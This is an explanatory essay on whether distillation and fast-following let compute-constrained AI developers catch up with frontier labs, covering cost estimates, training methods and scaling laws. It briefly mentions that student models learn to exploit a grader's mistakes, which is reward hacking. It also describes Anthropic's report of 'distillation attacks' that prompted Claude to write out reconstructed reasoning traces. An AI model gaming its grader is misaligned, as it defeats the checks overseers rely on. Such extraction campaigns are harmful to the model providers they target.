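# Distillation and fast-following as a substitute for frontier compute

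## What are distillation and fast-following, and what would they replace?

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Fast-following means reproducing a leading developer's methods soon after that developer publishes them, lets them leak, or shows that the result is possible. People discuss both practices as possible substitutes for computing power because they let a company with few chips benefit from computing that another company has paid for.

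Very few companies have computing power on the largest scale. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, tentatively estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips and Anthropic probably had more than a million. Epoch AI puts only Google, Meta and xAI in the same class. A developer with several times less computing power than these leaders is compute-constrained. Many such developers are Chinese, but they also include universities, nonprofits and smaller Western companies.

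"Distillation" has a narrow sense and a broad one. In the narrow sense, which goes back to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, a student model learns to match a teacher model's full set of probabilities for what comes next in a text. This technique is now called logit distillation, because most people use "distillation" more broadly. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in the language-model newsletter Interconnects, defines the everyday sense as using a stronger model's outputs to teach a weaker one.

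Distillation is common and not in itself illegal. Developers routinely make small, cheap models by distilling their own large ones, and Anthropic called distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" in a statement quoted by Interconnects. The restrictions usually come from providers' terms of service, which have for years barred customers from distilling for competitive purposes. The dispute is over rivals who distill anyway. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts cited in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) say this is not the only explanation for the companies' progress.

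### How developers train a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce text, it selects one, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation. The model's parameters are the numbers it uses to compute these probabilities, and training adjusts them. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, but many current designs use only a fraction of them, called the active parameters, for any one token.

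Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that the adjusting takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A standard rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model with 37 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would therefore need about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) converts such figures into money by dividing the FLOP by the number of operations a chip actually performs in an hour, which is well below its rated peak, and multiplying by the hourly rent. Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market, has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If it runs at a quarter of that peak and rents for $2 an hour, training the example model takes 3.7 million chip-hours and costs about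 $7.5 million. The paper allows for 15% to 35% of peak and $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, so the same run could cost between $4 million and $19 million.

Models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The resulting model has broad knowledge and can continue any text, but it does not reliably answer questions. Mid-training continues the same task on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset with more mathematics, code and long documents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to predict example answers written by people or other models.

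In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded attempts. When the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A teacher's outputs are easier to use in mid-training and SFT, where the student only has to predict existing text, than in reinforcement learning, where it learns from its own attempts.

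### What computing power buys

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs, which produce the models the public sees, made up roughly a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024. The rest went to other work, including experiments. A technique that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so researchers have to test it at several sizes before they risk a full run on it. Some of the models this work produces are never released.

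Developers also use computing power to produce synthetic data, which is training text that a model has written or rewritten. Interconnects calls it arguably the most useful tool in the day-to-day work of improving models. Producing it takes a great many chip-hours, but a developer without the chips can buy the equivalent from a competitor through an API, the paid connection over which a customer's software sends requests to a model. The customer pays only for what it uses and doesn't have to make a large financial commitment to a cluster. Interconnects describes distillation in these terms, as a shortcut to more compute, and notes that American groups use it too. The developers of Olmo 3, an open American model, had no comparable computing resources of their own, so they used cloud credits and millions of chip-hours on a government supercomputer for their synthetic data.

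The last large use of compute is inference, which means running finished models for customers. Copying does little to replace it. A distilled model may be smaller and so need less compute to run, but every answer still needs chips, and a follower with many users needs many of them. Distillation and fast-following could replace some of the experiments, some of the data generation and, where a student model learns more from each token, some of the training run.

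### The size of the handicap

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. The comparison comes from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether companies with far less computing power can compete at the frontier. Epoch AI could make this comparison because MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. Epoch AI's figures cover different periods, so the last column scales them to a full year.

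| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Total at an annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All of 2025 | $4,100m | $2,700m | $6,800m |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142m | $38m | $240m |
| Zhipu | January to June 2025 | $183m | $9m | $384m |

By this calculation, Anthropic spent about 11 times as much as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Each company competes alone, though, and Anthropic spent about 28 times as much as MiniMax and 18 times as much as Zhipu. On R&D compute alone, which is the part that improves models, Anthropic spent about 7 times as much as the two combined.

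These ratios are all rough. Anthropic's figures come from press reports of its finances, and Epoch derived the inference figure from a reported profit margin and calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative. Doubling a half-year's spending also understates the annual total for a fast-growing company, so the true gap in 2025 may have been a little narrower than the table shows.

The gap was no narrower a year later. Huxiu's *Anthropic公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese business report that compares Anthropic's share prospectus with the accounts of Zhipu and MiniMax, reports that the prospectus put Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion. The two Chinese companies' entire R&D budgets and costs of sales for the same months come to roughly $0.8 billion. Much of that went on salaries, but even if all of it had gone on compute, Anthropic would still have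 spent eleven times as much. The investment-research firm Sacra puts Anthropic's spending for the third quarter alone at $9.9 billion, more than in the whole first half.

In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan attributed the shortage to both limited capital and American export controls on advanced chips. Chan compared the $53 billion that Alibaba plans to invest in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* estimates China's overall AI buildout at 15% to 20% of the American level.

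### Three routes and one test

A developer in this position has to get more out of each chip. Epoch AI sees three ways to do this: invent better methods faster than the leaders, replicate the leaders' methods, or use the leaders' models, mainly by training on their outputs. The second is fast-following, and the third is mostly distillation.

Whether any of them closes the gap depends on a condition that is easy to overlook. A trick has to help the follower more than it helps the leader. If both sides learn to train the same model with a third of the compute, both are better off and the gap between them is exactly what it was. In symbols, let C be each side's compute and g the factor by which a trick multiplies what that side gets from it:

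remaining gap = (C of leader ÷ C of follower) × (g of leader ÷ g of follower)

If the leader starts with a tenfold advantage, a trick that triples only the follower's efficiency narrows the gap to 3.3-fold. If the same trick also doubles the leader's efficiency, the gap is 6.7-fold. To close the gap entirely, the trick would have to multiply the follower's efficiency by ten times as much as it multiplies the leader's.

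Epoch thinks invention does badly on this test, because testing ideas takes compute and some of the best ideas help more at larger scale. The leaders can also pay more for talent. Epoch puts junior researchers' salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at about twice DeepSeek's, after adjusting for the cost of living. The Transformer (the design underlying modern language models) and the first reasoning models both came from companies rich in compute. This suggests that compute helps invention but doesn't prove it, since Epoch concedes that the inventors may not have needed all that compute. There is still a case for invention, because scarcity pushes researchers towards efficient designs and a company with smaller training runs loses less when a risky idea fails. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for doing much with little, devised both a form of attention that cuts the memory a model needs while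 running (MLA) and a reinforcement learning procedure that needs less compute (GRPO).

Replication poses a different difficulty because knowledge flows both ways between leaders and followers. Researchers move between them, and the leaders read the followers' papers. Chinese developers often publish their methods and release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, while the American leaders keep most of their methods and models private, so copying may be easier for the leaders. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. The borrowing is therefore mutual, but the gains may not be equal, because building a product on a Chinese model does not by itself improve the best American one.

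Using rivals' models passes the test best, because the follower has a stronger teacher available and the leader, by definition, does not. The leader can still generate training data with internal models that it never releases. Epoch AI guesses, and stresses that it is a weak guess, that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. The saving factor is how many times less compute a follower needs to reach a given level of capability because it can learn from a leader. This factor may differ between skills. Epoch expects much larger savings for a developer that wants a few narrow abilities than for one that wants the teacher's whole range.

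*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) gives a longer list of routes. It divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, which includes smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and returning researchers as well as distillation. Smuggled chips are additional compute, so they reduce the handicap directly instead of making up for it. Leaders can buy training environments too, and the asymmetry test also applies to these.

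### Two meanings of "substitute"

The claim that copying can substitute for compute may mean that a follower can reach a level the leaders reached some time ago, for a fraction of what they paid. Or it may mean that a follower can match the leaders at the current frontier with a fraction of their compute. The second claim is much stronger, and evidence for the first does little to support it.

There is good evidence that followers reach capability levels the frontier reached earlier. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that in October 2026 the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cybersecurity skills, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, was at the level of the closed frontier six to seven months before. In a review of its 2025 findings, Epoch AI expected any capability that appears at the frontier to be widely available in less than a year. That may be all that matters to someone who is worried about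 the misuse of a particular capability or hopes to buy it cheaply.

Even here, copying does not account for all of the savings. Training methods improve every year, so the leader could also rebuild its own old model for less than it first paid. A fair estimate of the savings from copying compares the follower's cost with what a developer would pay today to reach the same level without a teacher model, rather than with the leader's original cost.

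Keeping level with the leaders is harder because they keep advancing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, grows at the same rate and uses equally good methods, it has the compute the leader had about 20 months earlier. Cutting the follower's compute needs by a factor of four would shorten the delay to about eight months, and removing it would take a factor of ten. This is a toy calculation, and its rough agreement with the lag in cybersecurity may well be luck, but it illustrates how a follower can make a large saving and still remain permanently some months behind.

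A follower that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release would still have to train its own model. If that took three months, as Epoch AI supposes, the leader would have three more months to move ahead. Replication and distillation both require someone else to go first, so Epoch thinks that, of the three routes, only invention gives a follower a chance of overtaking the leader. Catching up cheaply would still leave that follower closer to the front when it had an idea of its own.

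## How does training on another model's outputs work?

Distillation began as a way to make a company's own models cheaper to run. The most accurate image and speech recognizers were either very large or averaged the predictions of many models, and both kinds were too expensive to offer to many users. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained small models to imitate the predictions of such systems, including the probabilities they gave to wrong answers. Those probabilities contain information that a label such as "BMW" does not. In the paper's example, a good classifier very rarely mistakes a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is still far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot.

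### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model first computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts these scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Training works by reducing the loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from a target. In ordinary training the target is the one token that actually came next in the text, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. Logit distillation replaces this target with the teacher's whole distribution. If pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's, both at the same temperature, then:

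distillation loss = −T² × Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

Suppose the vocabulary has only four words and the text so far is "She poured the coffee into a". In this text the next word is "mug". The untrained student gives every word a probability of 0.25. At a temperature of 1, training pushes each logit up or down in proportion to the target probability minus the student's probability.

| Word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push when the target is "mug" | Push when the target is the teacher's distribution |
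|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.64 | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.39 |
| mug | 0.25 | 0.25 | +0.75 | 0 |
| glass | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| shoe | 0.01 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

The loss is 1.39 in both cases, but the corrections are very different. Training on the single word teaches the student that "mug" is possible and lowers the probabilities of "cup" and "shoe" equally. Training on the distribution teaches it that "cup" is the most likely word, "mug" already has about the right probability, and "glass" is a much more sensible guess than "shoe".

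With enough text, the student would learn the same thing from single words. If the teacher's probabilities are right, "cup" comes next 64% of the time, and the student's logit for it rises by 0.75. In the other 36% of cases, the logit falls by 0.25. The average change is 0.64 × 0.75 − 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.39, the same as the change from training on the teacher's distribution. So the teacher gives the student in one example an average that would otherwise take many examples to learn.

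Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, proved a version of this for a family of simple statistical models. Training with and without a teacher ends at the same solution, but the teacher removes random variation between examples, so the student gets there in fewer steps. They also trained small language models on texts of varying predictability. Distillation saved steps on all of them, and the most where the next word was hardest to predict. When one continuation is nearly certain, the teacher's full distribution adds little information beyond the word itself.

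Raising the temperature evens out the probabilities. At T = 2, the teacher's probabilities in the example become 0.47, 0.29, 0.18 and 0.06, so the unlikely words count for more in the loss. A higher temperature also shrinks the gradients by a factor of about T². The T² in the formula offsets this when a developer combines the distillation loss with the ordinary one.

Hinton and colleagues used a temperature of 20 for handwritten digits. A small network trained on the labels alone made 146 errors on the test images, while one also trained to match a large network's probabilities made 74, close to the large network's 67. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected its general bias against answering "3", it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It could only have learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave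 to "3" for images of other digits.

For language models, the temperature seems to matter less. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) got their best students at a temperature of 1. Dropping the ordinary loss worked about as well as the best mixture.

Leading companies use logit distillation on their own models. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google reports that it distilled the models of "Flash" size and below from a larger teacher. A vocabulary can have more than 100,000 tokens, and storing a probability for each one at every position in the training text would take an enormous amount of space. Google therefore stores only a limited number, k, at each position. This still multiplies the storage needed for the training data by k, which Google considered worthwhile for the gain in quality. At Anthropic, the smaller Claude model Sonnet was for a time ahead of the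 larger Opus, and Interconnects attributes much of this to good internal distillation from versions of Opus.

An outsider can do the same only with an open-weight teacher, because calculating the probabilities requires the model itself. If the two models divide text into different tokens, the teacher's probabilities refer to units that the student does not have. Methods exist to convert them, but they add work. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) describes an approximation that takes about half a second to calculate a single token's probability. The paper's distillation experiment used teacher probabilities computed in advance for only 7,500 training examples.

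### Learning from text alone

A company that wants to learn from a rival's closed model usually has access only to the API, which returns text. In the coffee example, it would receive the word "cup" but not the 0.64. According to Interconnects, logit distillation is impossible through such an API.

Training on another model's output text goes back to work on machine translation. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) had a large model translate every sentence in its training set, kept its highest-scoring output for each, and trained a small model on those translations as if people had written them. The best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality, even though a single translation captures little of the teacher's full probability distribution. In the German–English experiments, the teacher's translation carried on average only 1.3%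 of its total probability.

Text still contains information about the distribution, because each answer is sampled from it. A customer who asked for the coffee sentence a hundred times would get "cup" about 64 times. A whole essay has far too many possible versions to recover the proportions this way, but a student trained on many answers to many prompts still learns from the same distribution, with more noise.

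With a modern chat model, the follower collects prompts that cover the skills it wants, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It then runs SFT on the pairs. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is:

SFT loss = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The sum covers only the tokens of the answer, since the student doesn't need to learn to write the prompts. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out two weaknesses in this kind of training. The student sees only good answers, so it never learns which of its own habits to avoid. It also learns to continue only text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own, and an early mistake can lead to a situation the examples didn't cover. *SODA* reduces both problems by collecting the student's own answers to the same prompts before training, then training it to prefer the teacher's.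 On-policy distillation, in which a teacher corrects text that the student writes during training, addresses them more thoroughly.

### Reasoning traces and rejection sampling

For a difficult problem, the teacher's answer is often less useful to the student than the working that leads to it. One training example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is a competition problem whose answer is 12. A student trained on this answer alone would learn almost nothing about how to find it. The example also includes a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. The trace moves from a geometric picture to calculus, reduces the problem to factoring 289, and checks the result. Mathematics traces in this dataset average about 6,100 tokens, and SFT trains the student to predict every token.

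Providers of closed models usually hide reasoning traces or show only summaries, so a follower may try to reconstruct them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out, and attributes them to DeepSeek. Such a trace may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, but it can still be good training material if the steps are sound.

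Rejection sampling removes many of the teacher's mistakes from the training data. The developer has the teacher answer each prompt several times, checks every answer and keeps only those that pass. If the teacher solves a problem one time in five, the probability of at least one success in sixteen attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%. The answers that are kept can be far more accurate than the teacher's typical answer. The method becomes expensive for hard problems, since a teacher that succeeds one time in a hundred needs about a hundred attempts for each example.

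DeepSeek used this method on one of its own models to prepare the data for R1. Where a rule could not check an answer, V3, another of its models, compared it with a reference answer. DeepSeek also threw out traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which DeepSeek added 200,000 on writing, translation and other general tasks. The full set has about 4.3 billion tokens. Checking the final answer cannot guarantee that the reasoning is right, because faulty steps sometimes lead to a correct answer.

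### The teacher as task writer, data cleaner and grader

Followers also use strong models without copying their answers. In Interconnects' view, most distillation is of this kind and rather benign. A developer uses many of the teacher's tokens to process existing data and ends up with a small amount of better text.

Reinforcement learning needs a large supply of tasks, and a strong model can write them. Anthropic says one aim of the campaigns it detected was to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks. A model can also help check solutions. The appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* includes a prompt for writing programs that generate large and awkward test inputs for coding problems, so that slow or incorrect solutions fail.

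Developers also use models to clean up web pages for training. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares two ways to rewrite them. In one, the model turns a page into clear, well-organized prose like Wikipedia's. In the other, it turns the content into questions and answers, which exposes the student model to a conversational format early in training. Rewriting can also remove the stray text and formatting that web scraping leaves in a page, as *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) illustrates. Rewritten datasets can be very large, and the one in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) contains 486 billion tokens. Most of the facts in such data come from the original pages, while the model provides the wording and arrangement.

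Grading matters most where no automatic check exists, as with medical advice. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used two OpenAI models to turn each question's reference answer into a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, each marked as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. It then trained smaller models, using their scores against these rubrics as rewards. A student trained this way may never receive any text the teacher wrote, only rewards based on the teacher's judgments.

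Using a strong model as a grader can be very cheap. In one experiment from *Autorubric* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash graded a 4-billion-parameter student model's answers over 50 training steps for about $12. Each step had 32 prompts with eight attempts at each, so Gemini graded 12,800 answers at about a tenth of a cent each. The student's average score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, then fell. Grading a larger student with longer answers would cost more.

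The choice of grader affects how good the trained model becomes. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained the same small model with five different graders and found that the resulting models differed substantially in quality. A developer that cannot afford to have a top model grade every output can distill its grading into a cheaper model. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a research agent that got most of its training rewards from a cheaper judge, which had been trained on a strong model's scores and explanations.

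Student models can also learn to exploit a grader's mistakes. For this reason, DeepSeek did not use trained graders for its mathematics and coding tasks, and used them only in the last 400 steps of R1's final stage of reinforcement learning.

### Where the teacher enters, and what it saves

| Training stage | What a teacher can supply | What the student does |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Rewritten web pages, or full probabilities if the developer has the teacher's parameters | Predicts the text or matches the probabilities |
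| Mid-training | Documents recast as questions and answers, worked solutions | Predicts the text |
| SFT | Answers and reasoning traces, usually filtered | Predicts the answers and traces |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, tests, rubrics and grades | Makes its own attempts and learns from the rewards |

In practice the stages alternate. DeepSeek began R1's training with SFT on a few thousand examples, then used reinforcement learning. The improved model produced the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples for another round of SFT, which also used the 200,000 general examples. DeepSeek finished with more reinforcement learning. Several developers have since added a further step. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), they train separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, then distill them all into one model.

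Training on a teacher model's outputs can save compute because someone has already used the compute needed to find good answers. DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, learned by reinforcement learning alone. At each of 10,400 steps, it made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in total, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. Its accuracy on a well-known mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek later trained small Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 finished examples, so they did not have to make attempts of their own. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), they did better than the small models DeepSeek tried to train directly with reinforcement learning.

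A weak model can make many attempts at a problem without ever solving it. DeepSeek's procedure compares the reward for each attempt with the average for its group of 16. If a small model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, there is a more than 99.8% chance that all 16 attempts will fail. Every reward then equals the average, and the model learns nothing about that problem, although the failed attempts use as much compute as successful ones. A single correct trace from a teacher gives it something to learn from immediately. Even when an attempt succeeds, reinforcement learning gives sparse feedback. *On-Policy Distillation*, a write-up from the American AI company Thinking Machines, notes that each attempt provides a fixed amount of information, however many tokens the model wrote.

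Some uses of a teacher model don't save the follower a search. A follower that pays for rewritten web pages is mainly buying chip-hours. Paying to use the teacher as a grader saves the follower from building its own, but the follower still has to run the student on its own chips to generate every attempt that gets graded.

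## When does having a teacher save compute, and when does the saving end?

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained hundreds of student models to answer this question. Their models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, and the longest runs used 512 billion tokens of English web pages. They wanted a scaling law, a formula fitted to many small training runs that predicts how good a larger model will be before it is trained. All the students learned by logit distillation on these pages during pretraining.

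The formula predicts a model's average loss on web text it has not seen. A loss of 2.0 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 13.5%, and a loss of 1.9 means about 15%. Reducing the loss even slightly can take a great deal of compute.

### The distillation scaling law

The student's loss, L_S, is the teacher's loss, L_T, plus a gap that depends on how well the student can imitate the teacher:

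L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T ÷ (d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

N is the number of parameters in the student and D is the number of tokens it trains on. L₀ is the loss the student would reach on D tokens without a teacher. The other letters are constants that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to 697 distillation runs.

The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more text, because both help it imitate the teacher. The factor L_T^(−c₀) grows as the teacher's loss falls, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. The middle bracket compares the teacher with what the student could have done alone. If the teacher is far better, this bracket is close to 1 and the gap stays wide. If the teacher is no better than the student would have been, the bracket is almost zero, and the student copies the teacher nearly perfectly but gains nothing by doing so.

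The table gives the predicted loss of a student with 7 billion parameters, calculated from the published constants. Each teacher was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute.

| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's loss | Student's loss after 140 billion tokens | Student's loss after 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | – | 2.02 | 1.91 |
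| 20 billion | 1.87 | 1.98 | 1.92 |
| 70 billion | 1.74 | 1.96 | 1.90 |
| 350 billion | 1.60 | 1.96 | 1.91 |
| 2 trillion | 1.49 | 1.96 | 1.93 |

Every teacher helps a student trained on 140 billion tokens. With a trillion, only the 70-billion-parameter teacher clearly helps, and the largest one makes the student worse than it would be without a teacher. These results are extrapolations, because the teachers are all larger than any model in the study. The formula can also be off by up to about 1%, or 0.02 here, so the differences in the last column may not be real. But Busbridge and colleagues saw the same pattern in the smaller models they trained.

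Based on these losses, the same model would need about 340 billion tokens of ordinary training to match the student that learned from the 70-billion-parameter teacher for 140 billion tokens, so the teacher cuts the student's training compute by a factor of about 2.5. The factor falls to about 1.6 at a trillion tokens, and the saving disappears by roughly 15 trillion.

### Counting the teacher's compute

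So far the teacher has been free. Busbridge and colleagues add up three costs, which in simplified form are:

total compute ≈ 6 × N × D + 2 × N_T × D + 6 × N_T × D_T

The first term is the student's training. The second is the cost of running the teacher over the student's training text, where N_T is the number of parameters in the teacher. Running a model takes only two operations per parameter per token, because the other four in the usual rule of thumb go on working out how to adjust the parameters. The third term is the teacher's own training on D_T tokens. (The full version adds small corrections that matter mainly for small models.)

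Training a 7-billion-parameter student on a trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. Scoring those tokens with a 70-billion-parameter teacher takes 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, more than three times as much. Training that teacher on 1.4 trillion tokens would take another 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Without a teacher, the smaller model would need about 1.6 trillion tokens, or 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, to reach the same loss.

| What the developer pays for | Compute in this example | Finding of Busbridge and colleagues |
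|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 4.2 × 10²² | Beats ordinary training below a threshold |
| Student's training and scoring | 1.8 × 10²³ | Can beat ordinary training below a threshold, with a suitable teacher |
| Student's and teacher's training | 6.3 × 10²³ | Never beats ordinary training for a single student |
| All three | 7.7 × 10²³ | Never beats ordinary training for a single student |

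In this example, a developer that has to run the teacher itself uses almost three times as much compute as it would for ordinary training. A smaller teacher trained on far more text would be better. A teacher with 15 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, has a loss of about 1.78, not much worse than the larger teacher's 1.74, and takes about a fifth as much compute to run. This teacher reduces total compute by about a quarter for a student that trains on 140 billion tokens, but saves nothing for one that trains on a trillion.

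Distillation saves compute when somebody has already trained the teacher or will use it for other things, and when the student's budget is below a threshold. The threshold exists because a model of a given size has a minimum loss, which ordinary training approaches as the amount of text grows. A well-matched teacher gets the student close to that minimum sooner but cannot lower it, and a badly matched teacher stops the student from reaching it. Larger students need more text to get near their minimum, so the threshold rises with student size.

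Training a teacher just to distill it into one student doesn't produce a better student than spending the same total compute on training the student directly, however much compute is available. At best, with enormous amounts of compute, the two methods produce equally good students.

Busbridge and colleagues also estimate that a student with 500 million parameters reaches a loss of 2.4 with about three-quarters of the compute of ordinary training, and that one with 10 billion reaches 2.2 with about half. They label both figures as including the teacher's training, which seems to be a slip, because they say in the preceding paragraph that this case always takes more compute than ordinary training. The figures make sense if the teacher already exists.

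### Why a better teacher can produce a worse student

The rise in the student's loss at the bottom of the first table is called the capacity gap, where strengthening the teacher beyond some point makes the student worse. As the teachers in the study improved, their students matched their predictions less closely, until the imitation errors outweighed the benefit of a better teacher.

Busbridge and colleagues prove, in a simple mathematical model, that a better teacher can produce a worse student. Suppose a problem has four parts, each with a true weight of 1, and the squares of a model's weights can add up to no more than 1. The student can represent only the first two parts. If the teacher also represents only those two, it gives each a weight of 0.71 and the student copies it, so both have an error of 1.47. If the teacher represents all four, it gives each a weight of 0.5, and its error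 falls to 1.00. But the student's error rises to 1.58, because it can still copy only the first two parts, and the teacher has lowered their weights to fit in two parts the student cannot learn.

This model is far simpler than a language model, but it explains why the capacity gap doesn't depend on size alone. An earlier paper, *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023), proposed that the best teacher is about two and a half times as large as the student. Busbridge and colleagues treat this kind of rule as a special case. In their experiments, a teacher's size and the length of its training affected the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher with a lot of training could be too strong for its student, just as a large one could.

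Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, agree only in part. They paired a student of 1.7 billion parameters with 24 teachers of different sizes and amounts of training. When the students learned mainly from the teacher, the teacher's loss predicted how much the student improved on unseen text from the training dataset, whatever the teacher's size. It was a poor predictor of improvement on 15 standard benchmarks. The best teacher on those benchmarks was the same size as the student and was trained on 300 billion tokens. It improved the student's accuracy by 4.3%. A teacher of 8 billion parameters with the same training had a much lower loss but improved accuracy by only 2.8%. Even a teacher that was smaller than the student and trained on less text improved it by 1.3%. These comparisons leave out the teacher's compute, and the best teacher took six times as much compute to train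 as its student.

A student can also reach a lower loss than its teacher. In experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, this happened when the student was larger than the teacher and trained on a moderate amount of text. With much more text, the student's loss rose back towards the teacher's, because a large enough student eventually learns to copy the teacher's mistakes too. The scaling law cannot produce a student loss below the teacher's, since it only adds positive terms to the teacher's loss. Busbridge and colleagues don't explain how the student gets ahead.

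### What carries over to a follower

By this accounting, a follower that learns from a rival's model is well placed, because the rival has already trained the teacher. If the follower uses an API, it pays for the second term in money rather than chip-hours. If it downloads an open-weight teacher, it has to run the model itself, so the teacher's size matters a lot. A compute-constrained developer is also more likely than a leader to be below the threshold.

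The sizes of the savings carry over less well. Busbridge and colleagues tested only training on probabilities, which a follower usually can't get from a closed model. They expect their broader findings to hold for training on text, but say they cannot be sure and call for a controlled study. One of their side experiments suggests that a student can do without most of the probabilities. When they kept only the teacher's 128 most likely tokens at each position, the student's loss rose by 0.11, but the increase disappeared when they also gave the actual next token 30% of the weight in training. Keeping only the most likely token did more harm because it made students overconfident, and longer training made this worse. Text sampled normally from a teacher should not cause the same problem, since it still includes less likely tokens.

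The study also measured how well models predict web pages. Most of the models did little better than chance on school mathematics problems and on a broad test of exam questions, so we can infer little about reasoning from the law. As *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the law describes teachers that score existing text during pretraining.

I think this last limitation could make the law too pessimistic about followers.

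In the study, ordinary training catches up with distillation because there is always more web text to learn from. Worked solutions to hard problems are much scarcer, so a teacher that supplies them may save compute for longer.

### Scaling studies of post-training

No study has yet extended Busbridge and colleagues' analysis of distillation from probabilities to text-only distillation, but several from 2026 cover parts of the question. In *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions, on 10,000 to 939,000 examples. The teacher, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, had been trained on the same examples. With 10,000 examples, distillation beat plain SFT by up to 5 percentage points. With all 939,000, the 8-billion-parameter student averaged 51.6% after SFT, 51.5% after distillation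 from probabilities and 50.5% after distillation from the teacher's text.

The saving ended because the teacher no longer provided any useful information beyond what was in the examples. When Liu and colleagues switched to a stronger teacher with much broader training, the student gained about 4 points even on the full dataset. A rival's frontier model is more like this second teacher, since it has learned from data and experiments the follower doesn't have.

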